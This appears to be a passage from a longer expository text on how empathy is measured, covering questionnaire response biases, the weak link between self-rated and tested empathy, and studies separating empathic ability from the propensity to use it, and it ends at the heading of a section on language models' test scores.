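People taking the Toronto questionnaire rate how often each of its 16 statements is true of them: never, rarely, sometimes, often or always. For eight items, the scores run from 0 for "never" to 4 for "always". The other eight (numbers 2, 4, 7, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15) are reverse-keyed, so "never" earns 4 points and "always" earns 0. For example, someone who says they never become irritated when another person cries gets 4 points for that item. The total can range from 0 to 64.

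Suppose Maria is in a hurry and ticks "never" all the way down the page. She gets nothing for the eight ordinary items and 8 × 4 = 32 points for the reverse-keyed ones, so her total is 32. If she had ticked "always" throughout, the two halves would have swapped and the total would still have been 32. The same is true of any answer that she repeats. If *a* is its value from 0 to 4, then

total = 8*a* + 8(4 − *a*) = 32

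Maria's answers contradict each other. She reported that she never feels protective when she sees someone being exploited, but also that she never lacks pity for someone who is being treated unfairly. Her total of 32 doesn't reveal this, because someone who sincerely answers "sometimes" to every item gets the same total.

A score of 32 is the midpoint of the scale but well below average. The three samples that Spreng and colleagues tested averaged between 44.5 and 47.3, with standard deviations of about 7.5, so Maria scored between 1.6 and 2 standard deviations below the average student. Anyone who saw only her total would conclude that she has unusually little empathy, but she didn't read the questions. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that favours one answer regardless of the item.

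### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which is called agreement bias, or acquiescence. If agreement always raised the score, these people would appear very empathic. Reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score, counteract this bias. For example, if someone shifts every answer on the Toronto items one step towards "always", she gains eight points on the ordinary items and loses eight on the reverse-keyed ones, so her total stays the same, provided that none of her answers was already at the top of the scale.

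The other scales offer less protection against people who agree with every item. Only four of the QCAE's 31 items are reverse-keyed, and only one of those is in the cognitive half. Each item is worth 1 to 4 points, so someone who strongly agrees with all 19 cognitive items scores 73 out of 76. On Davis's perspective-taking subscale, two of the seven items are reverse-keyed. Someone who gives the highest rating to all seven scores 20 out of 28, which is above the average for both men and women, even though they have said both that they look at everybody's side and that they don't waste time on other people's arguments.

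Reverse-keyed items also have drawbacks. A person who answers "never" to the statement that other people's misfortunes do not disturb her much has to work through a double negative. The items can also make a scale split into two factors. Spreng and colleagues found a single factor when they retested the questionnaire on 79 students, but *The association positive and negative empathy have with depressive symptoms* describes later research that found two, one for the positively worded items and one for the reverse-keyed items. That study treats the second factor as callousness. Callousness may be more than a lack of warmth, but the two factors could also come from the wording alone. Answers to these 16 items cannot show which explanation is right, because all the callous statements are reverse-keyed and none of the warm ones are.

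Translation can also upset a scale's balance. The systematic review *Empathy* reports that the developers of a Turkish version had problems with three items and recommended dropping them. That leaves 13 items, an odd number, so the two halves can no longer cancel exactly.

### The wish to look good

Socially desirable answering is describing oneself as better than one is, whether to impress the researcher or to preserve a flattering self-image. Balanced items don't prevent this, because a person who wants to seem kind can pick the kind answer to each statement. She says that she always enjoys making others feel better and never finds their tears irritating, and she scores near 64.

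Konrath considers the empathic concern and perspective-taking subscales of Davis's index especially vulnerable to this bias. But she also reports that people's scores on the index correlate with ratings from siblings and friends, and that empathic concern correlates with helpful behaviour. Both correlations would be hard to explain if people answered only to flatter themselves.

Differences between groups are harder to interpret. Women in Davis's final sample scored higher than men on all four subscales, by 2.6 points on empathic concern but only 1.2 on perspective taking. Women may feel more concern, or they may be more willing to describe themselves as concerned because people expect it of them. Changes over time raise the same problem. Konrath and her colleagues found that empathic concern and perspective-taking scores fell among American college students between 1980 and 2009. Students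 may have begun to care less about others, or they may have become more willing to admit to a lack of concern.

### The case for measuring self-perception

Trait theorists accept that questionnaires record what people believe about themselves, and they don't consider this a defect. Petrides and Mavroveli offer "trait emotional self-efficacy" as another name for what they measure, which makes clear that the score reflects people's confidence in their emotional capacities. Such beliefs can affect behavior even when the beliefs are wrong. A man who is convinced that he is bad at comforting others may avoid a grieving friend whom he would have comforted well. On this view, the cognitive items of the Basic Empathy Scale are a reasonable measure of how perceptive people think they are.

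Petrides and Mavroveli support their case by citing outcomes that trait emotional intelligence scores predict. Higher scores go with better ratings of social behaviour from teachers and classmates, and with fewer unauthorised absences from school. In one study of adolescents, trait scores correlated at −.31 with deliberate self-harm. Higher scores also go with greater happiness and less depression, but this is weaker evidence because the questionnaire includes facets for happiness, optimism and self-esteem. The teachers' ratings and school absences are better evidence because they don't depend on the pupils' descriptions of themselves. Petrides and Mavroveli also report that the links with most personality disorders remained after researchers allowed for people's general mood.

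These results are for emotional intelligence as a whole, of which empathy is only a small part. The evidence for the empathy scales themselves is more mixed. Heyers and colleagues describe a study in which people with higher scores on Davis's index also gave higher empathy ratings when they watched sad film clips, but both measures were self-reports. Konrath cites research in which trainee hospital doctors who scored lower on perspective taking and empathic concern were more likely to report medical errors later. Less empathic doctors may make more mistakes, or candid doctors may be more willing to admit both to errors and to a lack of sympathy.

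D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared perspective-taking scores with choices that involved real money. Each of 652 participants chose one of three ways to divide 96 points among themselves and three strangers, knowing that their choice might determine everyone's payment. The most equal division cost the chooser 6 points, or 18 cents, compared with the most selfish one. Among people with high perspective-taking scores, those who took longer to decide were slightly less generous. There was no clear relation among people with low scores. The researchers suggest that habitual perspective takers think of the others immediately, so thinking longer mostly reminds them of the cost to themselves. This interpretation is tentative because the effect was modest, very little money was at stake, and response time is only a rough guide to what people were thinking. The hypothesis is about what people do without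 being asked, which a test that told them to take someone else's perspective would not have measured.

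## Why the two kinds of score barely agree in people

People who say they understand others well do only slightly better on tests of this skill than people who say they don't. Psychologists have found this with many questionnaires, tests and groups of people. Possible reasons include noisy tests, questionnaires that measure something else, and people not knowing how skilled they are.

### The size of the relation

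Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-ratings of cognitive empathy accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in test performance, a correlation of about .10. Suppose a hospital wants to hire whichever of two applicants is better at reading patients' feelings. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the hospital would choose correctly about 53 times in 100 by picking the applicant with the higher questionnaire score, compared with 50 times by tossing a coin.

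Questionnaires about affective empathy, such as catching other people's moods, predicted performance about as well as questionnaires about skill at reading people. The relation was also similar in children and adults, and in clinical or forensic groups and other people. Publication bias, journals' preference for striking results, made little difference to the estimates.

Hall and two colleagues had already found an average correlation of .12 in a meta-analysis in 2009. Individual results in the two meta-analyses ranged from −.24 to .48, so some questionnaires might agree with some tests much better than the averages suggest. Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, looked for such pairings in three studies with 2,376 participants, who were mostly young, white and female. Participants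 answered Davis's perspective-taking items and a questionnaire about how easily they catch other people's emotions, with separate scores for pleasant and unpleasant ones. The researchers compared these scores with performance on five tasks:

| Task | What participants did | Participants | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological motion | Named the emotion of a moving figure visible only as points of light | 1,756 | .62 |
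| Penn Emotion Recognition Test | Named the emotion in photographs of faces | 384 | .48 |
| Eyes Test | Chose a word for what someone was thinking or feeling from a photograph of their eyes | 1,473 | .72 |
| Empathic accuracy | Watched people describe events in their lives and continuously rated how the speaker felt | 841 | .64 |
| Affect sharing | Watched the same kind of video and continuously rated how they themselves felt | 536 | .70 |

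For the two video tasks, the answer key came from the speakers, who had rated their own feelings throughout. A participant scored well if her ratings rose and fell with the speaker's.

People who rated themselves higher on perspective taking did slightly better on the Eyes Test, the only link that passed all the researchers' statistical checks. The correlation was .11 before the researchers allowed for age, gender, social background and how well people understand their own emotions. This unadjusted correlation is the fairer one to compare with the meta-analyses, because trouble understanding one's own emotions may be part of why someone is bad at understanding other people's. An earlier study of only 47 people had found a moderate correlation between perspective taking and empathic accuracy, but Sunahara and her colleagues found none in a sample of 841.

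These tasks all measure how well people read others, but someone can read a friend's distress correctly and still say the wrong thing. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied what people write. Each of 968 participants had three short text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Language models also scored the participants' messages, giving credit for encouraging the other person to say more, showing understanding and validating feelings, and taking points off for unsolicited advice, dismissiveness and changing the subject to oneself.

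Two measures of trait empathy accounted for between 0 and 0.4 per cent of the variation in these scores. The scores themselves seem reasonable. When 150 people compared pairs of conversations, they preferred the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time if the scores were 5 points apart, and 93 per cent if they were 10 points apart. Their choices were close to chance when the gap was 1 point.

### Measures that agree better

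Some results are more favourable to the questionnaires. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, gave 227 people in Britain the QCAE and the photograph-based Multifaceted Empathy Test. For affective empathy, the questionnaire correlated at .31 with participants' ratings of how strongly they empathised with the people in the photographs, about three times the average in Murphy and Lilienfeld's meta-analysis. For cognitive empathy, the questionnaire and the test correlated at −.06, indistinguishable from zero.

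Talipski and colleagues pooled three studies with almost 800 participants and found small positive correlations between the ability to label facial expressions and self-rated empathy. For natural expressions, the correlation was .12 with cognitive empathy and .15 with affective empathy. For posed expressions, the correlations were .12 and .11. The researchers controlled for age, familiarity with faces like those in the test and, where they had measured it, general cognitive ability.

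The researchers describe the link with cognitive empathy as "small but robust", whereas Murphy and Lilienfeld call it negligible. The two teams hardly disagree about the numbers. A correlation of .12 means the two scores share about 1.4 per cent of their variation, which is enough to show that they are related but far too little to use one in place of the other.

### How much unreliable tests can explain

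Weak agreement between questionnaires and tasks is common in psychology. Sunahara and colleagues mention similar findings for self-control, risk preference and creativity. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) attribute the weak agreement to the poor reliability of many tasks and to differences in how people arrive at their answers.

Random error always weakens a correlation. In the standard model, a person's score is a true value plus an error, and the reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. Lucky guesses on a test have nothing to do with careless ticks on a questionnaire, so the errors add to the variation in each set of scores without making the two sets vary together. The result is

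*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of test)

This is the correction for unreliability turned the other way round. Suppose that self-ratings and skill truly correlate at .30, that the questionnaire has a reliability of .80, and that the test has a reliability of .60. A researcher should then expect to observe

.30 × √(.80 × .60) = .30 × .69 = .21

The apparent overlap falls from 9 per cent of the variation to about 4 per cent, but the observed correlation is still about twice the one that Murphy and Lilienfeld found. To bring a true correlation of .30 down to .10, the test would need a reliability of about .14, and the lowest alpha in the table is .48, for the Penn test.

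Correcting the published correlations for unreliability raises them only slightly. The questionnaire that Sunahara and her colleagues used had a reliability of at least .80 and their version of the Eyes Test had a reliability of .72, so their correlation of .11 rises to about .14. In the third study by Talipski and colleagues, the correlation between labelling natural expressions and self-rated cognitive empathy rises from .18 to .22.

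In the second study, the same expression test correlated at .46 with general cognitive ability but not significantly with self-rated cognitive empathy. If the test were too noisy to show a relation with empathy ratings, it should also have been too noisy to show one with general cognitive ability.

The correction may even be too large, because it usually relies on Cronbach's alpha. For a test with varied items, such as the Eyes Test, alpha can be much lower than the correlation between scores on two occasions. Using the higher figure would make the correction smaller, so random error would account for even less of the weak agreement.

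The tests also agree poorly with one another, which limits their correlation with self-ratings. If they measure different skills, no single self-rating could correlate strongly with all of them. In the study by Sunahara and colleagues, scores on the biological motion task correlated at .30 with the Eyes Test and at .14 with the Penn test, and most other pairs of tasks did not correlate significantly.

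If the biological motion task and the Penn test share a single skill that affects both scores equally, and nothing else links them, a perfect measure of that skill would correlate with each test at √.14, or about .37. A self-rating with a reliability of .80 could reach about .33 if people judged the skill accurately. Disagreement among the tests therefore greatly lowers the highest possible correlation between self-ratings and test scores, but leaves it well above the one researchers usually find. When tasks don't correlate at all, there may be no general skill for a statement such as "I am good at reading people" to describe.

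### Agreement between ratings

The correlation of .31 for affective empathy is weak evidence that the two kinds of score agree, because both scores are self-reports. On the affective part of the Multifaceted Empathy Test, participants rate each photograph from 0 to 9, and their score is the average rating. Someone who thinks of herself as warm, or who prefers the upper end of a scale, will tend to score high on both this part and the questionnaire.

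Utanğaç and Lander report other results that fit this pattern. The photograph ratings also correlated at .25 with the questionnaire's cognitive half, which is about understanding people, but not with how accurately participants named the emotions. The cognitive half correlated at −.75 with part of a psychopathy questionnaire on which high scores mean difficulty in understanding other people's emotions. People therefore described themselves consistently on the two questionnaires, but their descriptions were unrelated to their test scores. The researchers warn that items on the two questionnaires may overlap, which would explain some of this consistency.

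Participants in the affect-sharing video task also rated their own feelings, but they scored well only if their ratings followed the changes in the speaker's feelings. Sunahara and colleagues found that people who said they easily catch others' emotions did no better than anyone else, whether the videos were about pleasant or unpleasant events. The agreement between self-reports and task scores seems to disappear when a habit of giving high ratings can't contribute to it.

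The two tasks differ in other ways, though. One asks people how much they empathise with a stranger in a photograph, and the other asks how good or bad they feel while a stranger talks. People may also have some knowledge of how strongly they respond to others, since they can notice a lump in their throat more easily than a mistake about someone else's feelings. In Utanğaç and Lander's study, women rated themselves higher than men on both halves of the questionnaire, but not when they rated their responses to the photographs. If the photograph ratings only repeated people's general image of themselves, the same difference should have appeared there.

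### Different questions

Questionnaires and tests might disagree because they measure different things. Davis's perspective-taking items, for example, mostly concern trying to see another point of view rather than succeeding. Sunahara and colleagues suggest that people answer such items from general beliefs about themselves, while a task records what they do at one moment, when they may be tired or, as the researchers note, not very motivated.

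The two kinds of score may also disagree because people rating their own empathy probably think of their family and friends, while the tests show them strangers. Sunahara and her colleagues cite a study of daily life in which only 6 per cent of people's opportunities to empathise involved a stranger. A woman could be right that she understands her sister very well and still do badly on a test with 40 photographs of people she has never met.

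The difference between trying and succeeding does not seem to be the main problem, because questionnaires about success don't agree with the tests much better than other questionnaires do. Murphy and Lilienfeld found that the kind of empathy a questionnaire covered made no significant difference to this agreement. The QCAE's cognitive half is mostly about skill, and it correlated at −.06 with the test in Utanğaç and Lander's study. The difference between friends and strangers could still matter, because questions about skill rarely specify whose feelings the person should be reading. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge the feelings of someone they know well.

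The explanation works better for the study of written messages. Trait empathy in that study mostly meant feeling for other people, while the score depended on what participants wrote. Kumar and colleagues also gave some participants brief feedback from a language model between conversations, and those participants' scores rose by about one standard deviation. They probably learned that it is better to ask a man who has lost his job how he is coping than to tell him to update his CV, since they are unlikely to have become so much more compassionate within minutes. The researchers conclude that people can feel empathy without knowing how to express it.

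If the two kinds of measure capture different but real qualities, each should predict how people behave elsewhere. A study of medical students in Lausanne provides some evidence of this. *Simulated-patient evaluations during formative interviews predict exam performance better than self-reported empathy* (Carrard, Bourquin and colleagues, 2026) studied a practical exam in which experts grade students as they treat actors playing patients. The researchers tested 468 third-year and 399 fifth-year students, using several questionnaires to measure empathy and short videos of actors to measure emotion recognition.

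Self-reported empathy predicted exam performance with standardised coefficients of .17 in the third year and .15 in the fifth. (These coefficients are on roughly the same scale as correlations.) The emotion recognition test did about equally well, at .15 and .13. Neither predicted performance significantly once the researchers added ratings that the actors had given students in earlier practice interviews. The actors' ratings had an advantage, because part of the rating form came from the exam. Even so, the impression of someone who has just talked to a student seems to be a better guide to how she treats patients than her questionnaire or test score.

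### What people know about their own skill

Poor self-knowledge would explain why questions about skill predict test scores no better than questions about effort or feeling. The most direct evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who asked participants to rate themselves after each conversation. Eighty-seven per cent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but only 9 per cent had done so effectively according to the language models' scores. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74 and 18 per cent.

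Overconfidence alone cannot explain a weak correlation. If all participants overrated themselves by two points, the best would still give themselves the highest ratings and the correlation would not change. But the participants' ratings hardly followed their scores, accounting for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in showing understanding and 2.7 per cent in encouraging the other person to talk. Participants were judging a conversation they had just finished, so neither the difference between friends and strangers nor the difference between general habits and a single occasion can explain the result.

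Some of the disagreement may arise because participants and the scoring used different standards. The scoring defined showing understanding as paraphrasing what the other person had been through, but a participant who wrote "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" could reasonably think she had shown it. The comparison with human judges doesn't settle this, because it supports the overall scores more than the component scores. No single component significantly predicted which conversation the judges preferred.

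People seem to judge their ability to read others less accurately than their intelligence, for which self-ratings and test scores correlate at around .30. A likely reason is that children get years of marks for arithmetic but none for guessing what a classmate is feeling. In Utanğaç and Lander's study of people aged 18 to 60, older participants were clearly better at naming the emotions in photographs (age and score correlated at .42), but they rated their own cognitive empathy slightly lower than younger participants did.

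The wish to look good can further weaken the agreement between questionnaire and test scores if it is stronger in some people than in others. Sunahara and colleagues cite research in which people who reported more perspective taking and concern for others also reported making more effort to present themselves favourably. A modest person who reads others well may then score lower on the questionnaire than a vain person who doesn't, despite scoring higher on the test.

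But people know more about some of their emotional abilities than others. Sunahara and her colleagues also used a self-report questionnaire to measure alexithymia, which is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. People who reported more difficulty did worse on every task except the Penn test. For the Eyes Test, the standardised coefficient was −.19 for alexithymia, compared with .07 for perspective taking in the same analysis. The researchers note that the alexithymia questionnaire asks mainly about perceived ability, whereas their empathy questionnaires asked about tendencies. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because alexithymia also predicted affect sharing, a task in which participants reported their own feelings and did not have to identify anyone else's.

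People may have better evidence about how well they read their own emotions than about how well they read other people's. A man who cannot tell whether he is angry or sad usually notices that he is confused, but one who mistakes his wife's sadness for anger may feel sure he is right. Still, even alexithymia predicts performance only weakly. It accounted for just a further 2.8 per cent of the variation in Eyes Test scores.

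## What people can do and what they choose to do

Suppose two nurses work on the same ward. When Ruth tries to work out how a patient feels, she is right 80 per cent of the time, but she tries with only 40 per cent of her patients. Dan is right 60 per cent of the time and tries with 90 per cent. When they aren't trying, both still notice what 30 per cent of patients feel, because some people make it obvious. If *p* is the share of patients a nurse tries to read, *a* is how often the nurse is right when trying, and *s* is how often the nurse is right without trying, then

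share of patients understood = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*s*

Ruth understands 50 per cent of her patients and Dan understands 57 per cent, although Ruth would do much better on a test.

The quantity *p* is propensity, the tendency to use an ability without being told to. Performance tests don't measure it, because the people taking them are told to try. Some questionnaires include questions about it, such as Davis's perspective-taking items, but the answers also depend on how well people know themselves and how they want to appear. To measure propensity more directly, researchers can compare what people do with and without an instruction to use the ability, or let people choose whether to use it.

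### Empathy on request

The neuroscientists Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola began to distinguish ability from propensity after a brain-imaging study of offenders with psychopathy, a disorder whose signs include callousness, shallow emotions and manipulating others. Harma Meffert ran the study in Groningen under their supervision, comparing 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other people. Participants first watched short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, socially rejecting or neutral way. Meffert explains in TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* that she asked them to watch the clips as they would one of their favourite films.

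The researchers also asked participants to feel with the people in the clips. In another part of the study, they touched and hurt the participants' own hands in similar ways to find which brain regions respond when people have these experiences themselves. Some of the same regions become active when people watch someone else have them, and neuroscientists treat this vicarious activity as a sign of empathy.

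When the psychopathic offenders simply watched the actors, they showed less vicarious activity than the comparison group. When they tried to feel with the actors, the difference became much smaller. According to Yandell's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Keysers concluded that psychopathic offenders have a switch for empathy and that "by default, it seems to be off". If he is right, therapists could help these patients use the empathy they already have instead of trying to develop it. The University of Groningen (2013) reported this idea but said the researchers wanted more studies before anyone based a treatment on it.

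The evidence that the offenders can switch empathy on is indirect. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this kind of interpretation somewhat speculative because the findings are only about brain activity. A brain region that responds to a person's own pain can become active without that person understanding or caring about someone else's pain. The instruction to empathise might also have made the offenders try harder in general, which would itself change brain activity.

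Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, tested the effort explanation with 67 people who had criminal records. They interviewed each person using a checklist scored from 0 to 40, and 15 people scored 30 or more, the usual threshold for psychopathy. Participants looked at unpleasant pictures, such as snakes, dead bodies and people crying. The researchers told them to watch naturally, or to increase or decrease their emotional response.

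When watching naturally, the high-psychopathy group responded more weakly than the others in several brain regions. In the left insula, a region involved in emotion, the difference disappeared when participants tried to increase their emotion. The high-psychopathy group also responded more strongly in several regions when increasing their emotion than when decreasing it. Effort alone should not have produced this difference, because decreasing an emotion also takes effort.

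Shane and Groat asked people to change their own emotions because someone who tries to empathise may think harder about another person's pain without feeling anything. Their approach makes the brain activity more likely to reflect emotion, but it also makes the study less relevant to empathy, since a picture of a snake shows nobody to empathise with.

Other results suggest that psychopathy affects ability too. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013), people with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the insula and amygdala, two regions involved in emotion, even when they were deliberately imagining someone else in pain. Shane and Groat also cite research in which psychopathic people were worse at identifying negative emotions from faces and voices. But *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that people with strong psychopathic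 traits do about as well as others on tasks with instructions to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse on tasks without them. Low propensity probably explains only part of their lack of empathy.

It is also unclear whether the offenders were choosing not to empathise. Shane and Groat suggest that psychopathic people may be less motivated to respond emotionally, but may also pay less attention to the emotional parts of what they see. If the offenders didn't notice someone's distress, they weren't choosing to ignore it.

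### The exchange about autism

Keysers and Gazzola argued that researchers need to distinguish ability from propensity to describe empathy in both psychopathy and autism. They also hypothesized that propensity might be the best predictor of costly helping. This is plausible because people who encounter a stranger in need are seldom told to imagine how he feels.

In a letter to the journal that had published Meffert's study, Steven Gillespie, Joseph McCleery and Lindsay Oberman compared her results with research on autistic people. According to the University of Birmingham, they concluded that the brain's empathic response in autism seems to depend on whether the person being observed is familiar, while psychopathy may involve a complete failure of empathy. In *Reply*, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) emphasised instructions instead. They took the letter's evidence to suggest that autistic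 people's vicarious activity can be relatively normal when instructions encourage them to empathise, and abnormal without that encouragement.

Familiarity and instructions could both affect a person's response. If either does, an autistic person's weak response to a stranger in a video isn't good evidence that he is unable to empathise, and a normal response under instruction tells us little about his everyday behaviour. It is harder to accept that psychopathy involves a complete failure of empathy, because the offenders in Meffert's study responded much more normally when she asked them to empathise.

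### Choosing whether to empathise

People without any disorder also choose not to empathise. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues measured how often people do this using the Empathy Selection Task, in which participants repeatedly choose between a deck of cards that asks them to empathise and one that doesn't. In 11 studies with 1,204 people, the researchers found a "robust preference to avoid empathy", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Empathy Is Too Much Work for Many of Us*.

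Cameron thinks people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. He found that they avoided empathising with positive emotions as well as sad ones, which suggests that they aren't simply avoiding sadness because it is depressing. He thinks that people might empathise more if others encouraged them to believe they can do it well, according to Neuroscience News' *Empathy often avoided because of mental effort*.

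Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, used two versions of the task. Each has 40 rounds, and participants must wait at least ten seconds before submitting an answer, so they can't save time by picking the easier deck and rushing. In the affective version, the pictures show child refugees, and participants write about the child's feelings if they choose the "feel" deck or the child's appearance if they choose the "describe" deck. In the cognitive version, participants choose between a deck where they say whether their own reaction to a picture is positive or negative and a deck where they say how another named person is reacting to it.

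The researchers wanted to know why damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, so often changes how people treat others. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, who seemed to stop caring about other people's feelings after an explosion drove an iron rod through his head. Patients with damage in this area tend to struggle to recognise emotions in faces and voices, and the researchers expected them to also choose empathy less often. They tested 13 such patients, 13 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 people with no brain damage. The table gives the share of rounds in which each group chose to empathise.

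| Group | Affective version | Cognitive version |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 47% | 33% |
| Damage elsewhere | 44% | 33% |
| No brain damage | 37% | 31% |

The patients chose empathy at least as often as everyone else. A companion study, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, used the same task with 20 patients and also found no sign of reduced motivation. These patients may be willing to empathise but bad at it, the reverse of Meffert's offenders. But Scheffer and colleagues didn't test how well their patients could read emotions, so the evidence for poor ability comes from other people with similar damage. Their groups were also small, so they could have missed anything but a large difference.

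On average, participants avoided empathy in both versions, choosing it in 42 per cent of affective rounds and 32 per cent of cognitive ones. They rated the empathy decks as more effortful, which fits Cameron's account. But those who found empathy especially effortful did not choose it noticeably less often. Earlier studies had found a link between effort and choice, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed 120 participants to detect a moderate one reliably.

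An advantage of the task is that it records choices instead of asking people how empathetic they are. The wish to look good should, if anything, push people towards the empathy deck, yet they avoid it. However, a choice between two decks can't show whether someone dislikes empathising or just prefers the alternative. Participants are also told that empathy is an option, which people often aren't in everyday life. Scheffer and colleagues note that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage are known to "talk a good game" in the laboratory and then behave badly outside it. In an earlier experiment they describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game that involved dividing money. People in the comparison group gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but patients with this damage did not.

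### Effort in test scores and ability in self-ratings

Motivation also affects scores on tests that aim to measure only ability. In *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, Kyllonen and Kell (2018) explain this with a model adapted from the economists Heckman and Kautz. In their model, a test score depends on the ability the test targets and other abilities it happens to require, such as reading. It also depends on a person's lasting tendency to make an effort and on how hard she tries that day, which varies with the incentives and the situation.

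Effort can have a large effect on test scores. Kyllonen and Kell cite two meta-analyses in which motivated students outscored unmotivated ones by about 0.6 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average motivated student outscores about 73 per cent of unmotivated ones. The gap may be partly because better students care more about tests, but experiments with incentives suggest that effort itself affects scores.

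The clearest example is a test of coding speed, in which people match common words with four-digit numbers. Almost everyone knows enough to do it. In research by Segal that Kyllonen and Kell describe, about a third of participants did better when they had an incentive, while the rest did just as well without one. The two groups had equal scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, so those who needed an incentive did not seem less able. Scores on the coding test without incentives also predicted earnings 23 years later, even after Segal allowed for education and other test scores. The test seems to measure how hard people work on a dull task when the result doesn't matter.

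Effort can also fade during a test. On an international reading test in 2009, performance fell by 0.09 standard deviations from early to late questions among students in Finland and by 0.28 in Greece. Some of the difference between the two countries' scores was therefore due to persistence. Empathy tests used in research usually have no consequences for the people taking them, so someone who reads faces well may score low on a test of 36 photographs of eyes because they stopped trying partway through.

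Kyllonen and Kell recommend giving all respondents the same incentives and conditions. This makes scores easier to compare, but Segal's experiment showed that people respond differently to the same incentive. A researcher who wants to separate ability from effort can test people with and without an incentive and see whose scores change.

Self-ratings are meant to measure traits, but answering them also takes ability. In an international survey, 15-year-olds read about imaginary teachers and rated how much each one cared about students' learning. One teacher set homework every other day and always returned it before exams, while another set it once a week and never returned it in time. Students with lower test scores were more likely to give two teachers the same rating or to put them in the wrong order. Students who have trouble applying a rating scale to a short description of a teacher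 are likely to have trouble applying it to themselves.

People with high cognitive ability are also better at faking a favourable personality when researchers tell them to, by about half a standard deviation. If they want to seem kind, they can more easily work out which answers will help on an empathy questionnaire. They may do well on the empathy test too, because they have large vocabularies. The two scores would then agree for reasons unrelated to empathy, so the correlation of about .10 between self-ratings and test performance could even overstate how well people know their own skill.

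### Motivation and everyday performance

In Klehe and Latham's study of MBA students, motivation predicted ordinary teamwork with a standardised coefficient of .33, but had no significant effect during the week of maximum performance. The coefficient for ability was .29 in the ordinary term and .65 in the maximum week. Together, ability and motivation accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in ordinary teamwork. Students with higher ability also scored higher on motivation, so ability alone would have accounted for about 24 per cent, roughly a quarter less than the two measures together.

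The week worked roughly as intended. The group project counted for a quarter of the course grade, and the students knew that their teammates were evaluating them. Their average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the spread of ratings did not shrink significantly, as it should have if the pressure had made everyone try equally hard.

The measure of motivation also partly reflected ability. Interviewers asked students what they had done in difficult team situations, or what they would do, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 using a guide. A student who knew more about teamwork could give a better answer, which may be why more able students scored higher. Scores for what students said they would do correlated at .41 with ordinary teamwork and at .25 with teamwork in the maximum week. In Klehe and Latham's model, the .25 correlation arises because ability affected both the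 interview answers and the teamwork. This is reasonable, but the finding then depends on separating motivation from ability, which the interviews had partly mixed together.

### What a stable preference adds

Motivation can change from one day to the next. A nurse who skips a difficult conversation may be tired that day, or she may avoid such conversations whenever she can. Only the second is a stable preference, which is a disposition to choose the same way across wordings, orderings and contexts. Researchers need to observe repeated choices to establish that someone has a stable preference. Whether language models have any is a separate question.

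People's descriptions of their own preferences are useful but imperfect evidence. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are what they actually choose. Kyllonen and Kell describe research by Falk and colleagues that compared survey answers with decisions about real money. Pairs of survey questions about matters such as patience, trust and willingness to take risks correlated with the decisions at .38 to .58. The researchers had picked the questions that best predicted the decisions, so these figures are probably somewhat inflated. They are still much higher than the correlation between self-rated empathy and test scores, perhaps because people know what they would choose better than they know how well they read others.

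But sometimes people's actions are much more informative than their answers. At an Italian law school, students who enrolled late one year tended to enroll late again (r = .33 to .47 between years). Students who enrolled promptly over two years passed more exams (r = .42). Agreement with the statement "I procrastinate" correlated at only −.22 with prompt enrollment, and it predicted exam results less well than enrollment did.

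The evidence of stability is weaker for empathy. In the study by Scheffer and colleagues, people who chose empathy more often in one version of the task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of .39. Both versions took place in a laboratory, involved strangers and used a similar choice between decks, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether the same people choose to empathise with a partner or a patient.

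Where researchers can establish a stable preference, it changes what a test score means for everyday behaviour. If Ruth avoids thinking about her patients' feelings on most shifts, her high score describes what she would do if a doctor asked her how a patient was coping, but overestimates what she does the rest of the time. If Dan keeps choosing to think about his patients' feelings, and takes the test seriously, his lower score probably reflects a lack of skill. He would benefit from practice in reading emotions, whereas Ruth needs a reason to use the skill she has. Dan's preference alone doesn't make him more accurate, and he can try hard to read a patient and still understand them no better than Ruth does when she doesn't try.

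## Language models on tests with right answers

Language models usually beat the average person on written tests of emotional understanding, but it is less clear what their scores mean. In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the correct answer is that Alfonso will feel relieved. A student who gets this right has probably imagined being in his place. A language model may have done something comparable, or it may have read the question and its answer during training. To find out which, researchers have altered old tests, written new ones and put models in situations where they have to use what they infer.

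### Six models and five tests of emotional intelligence

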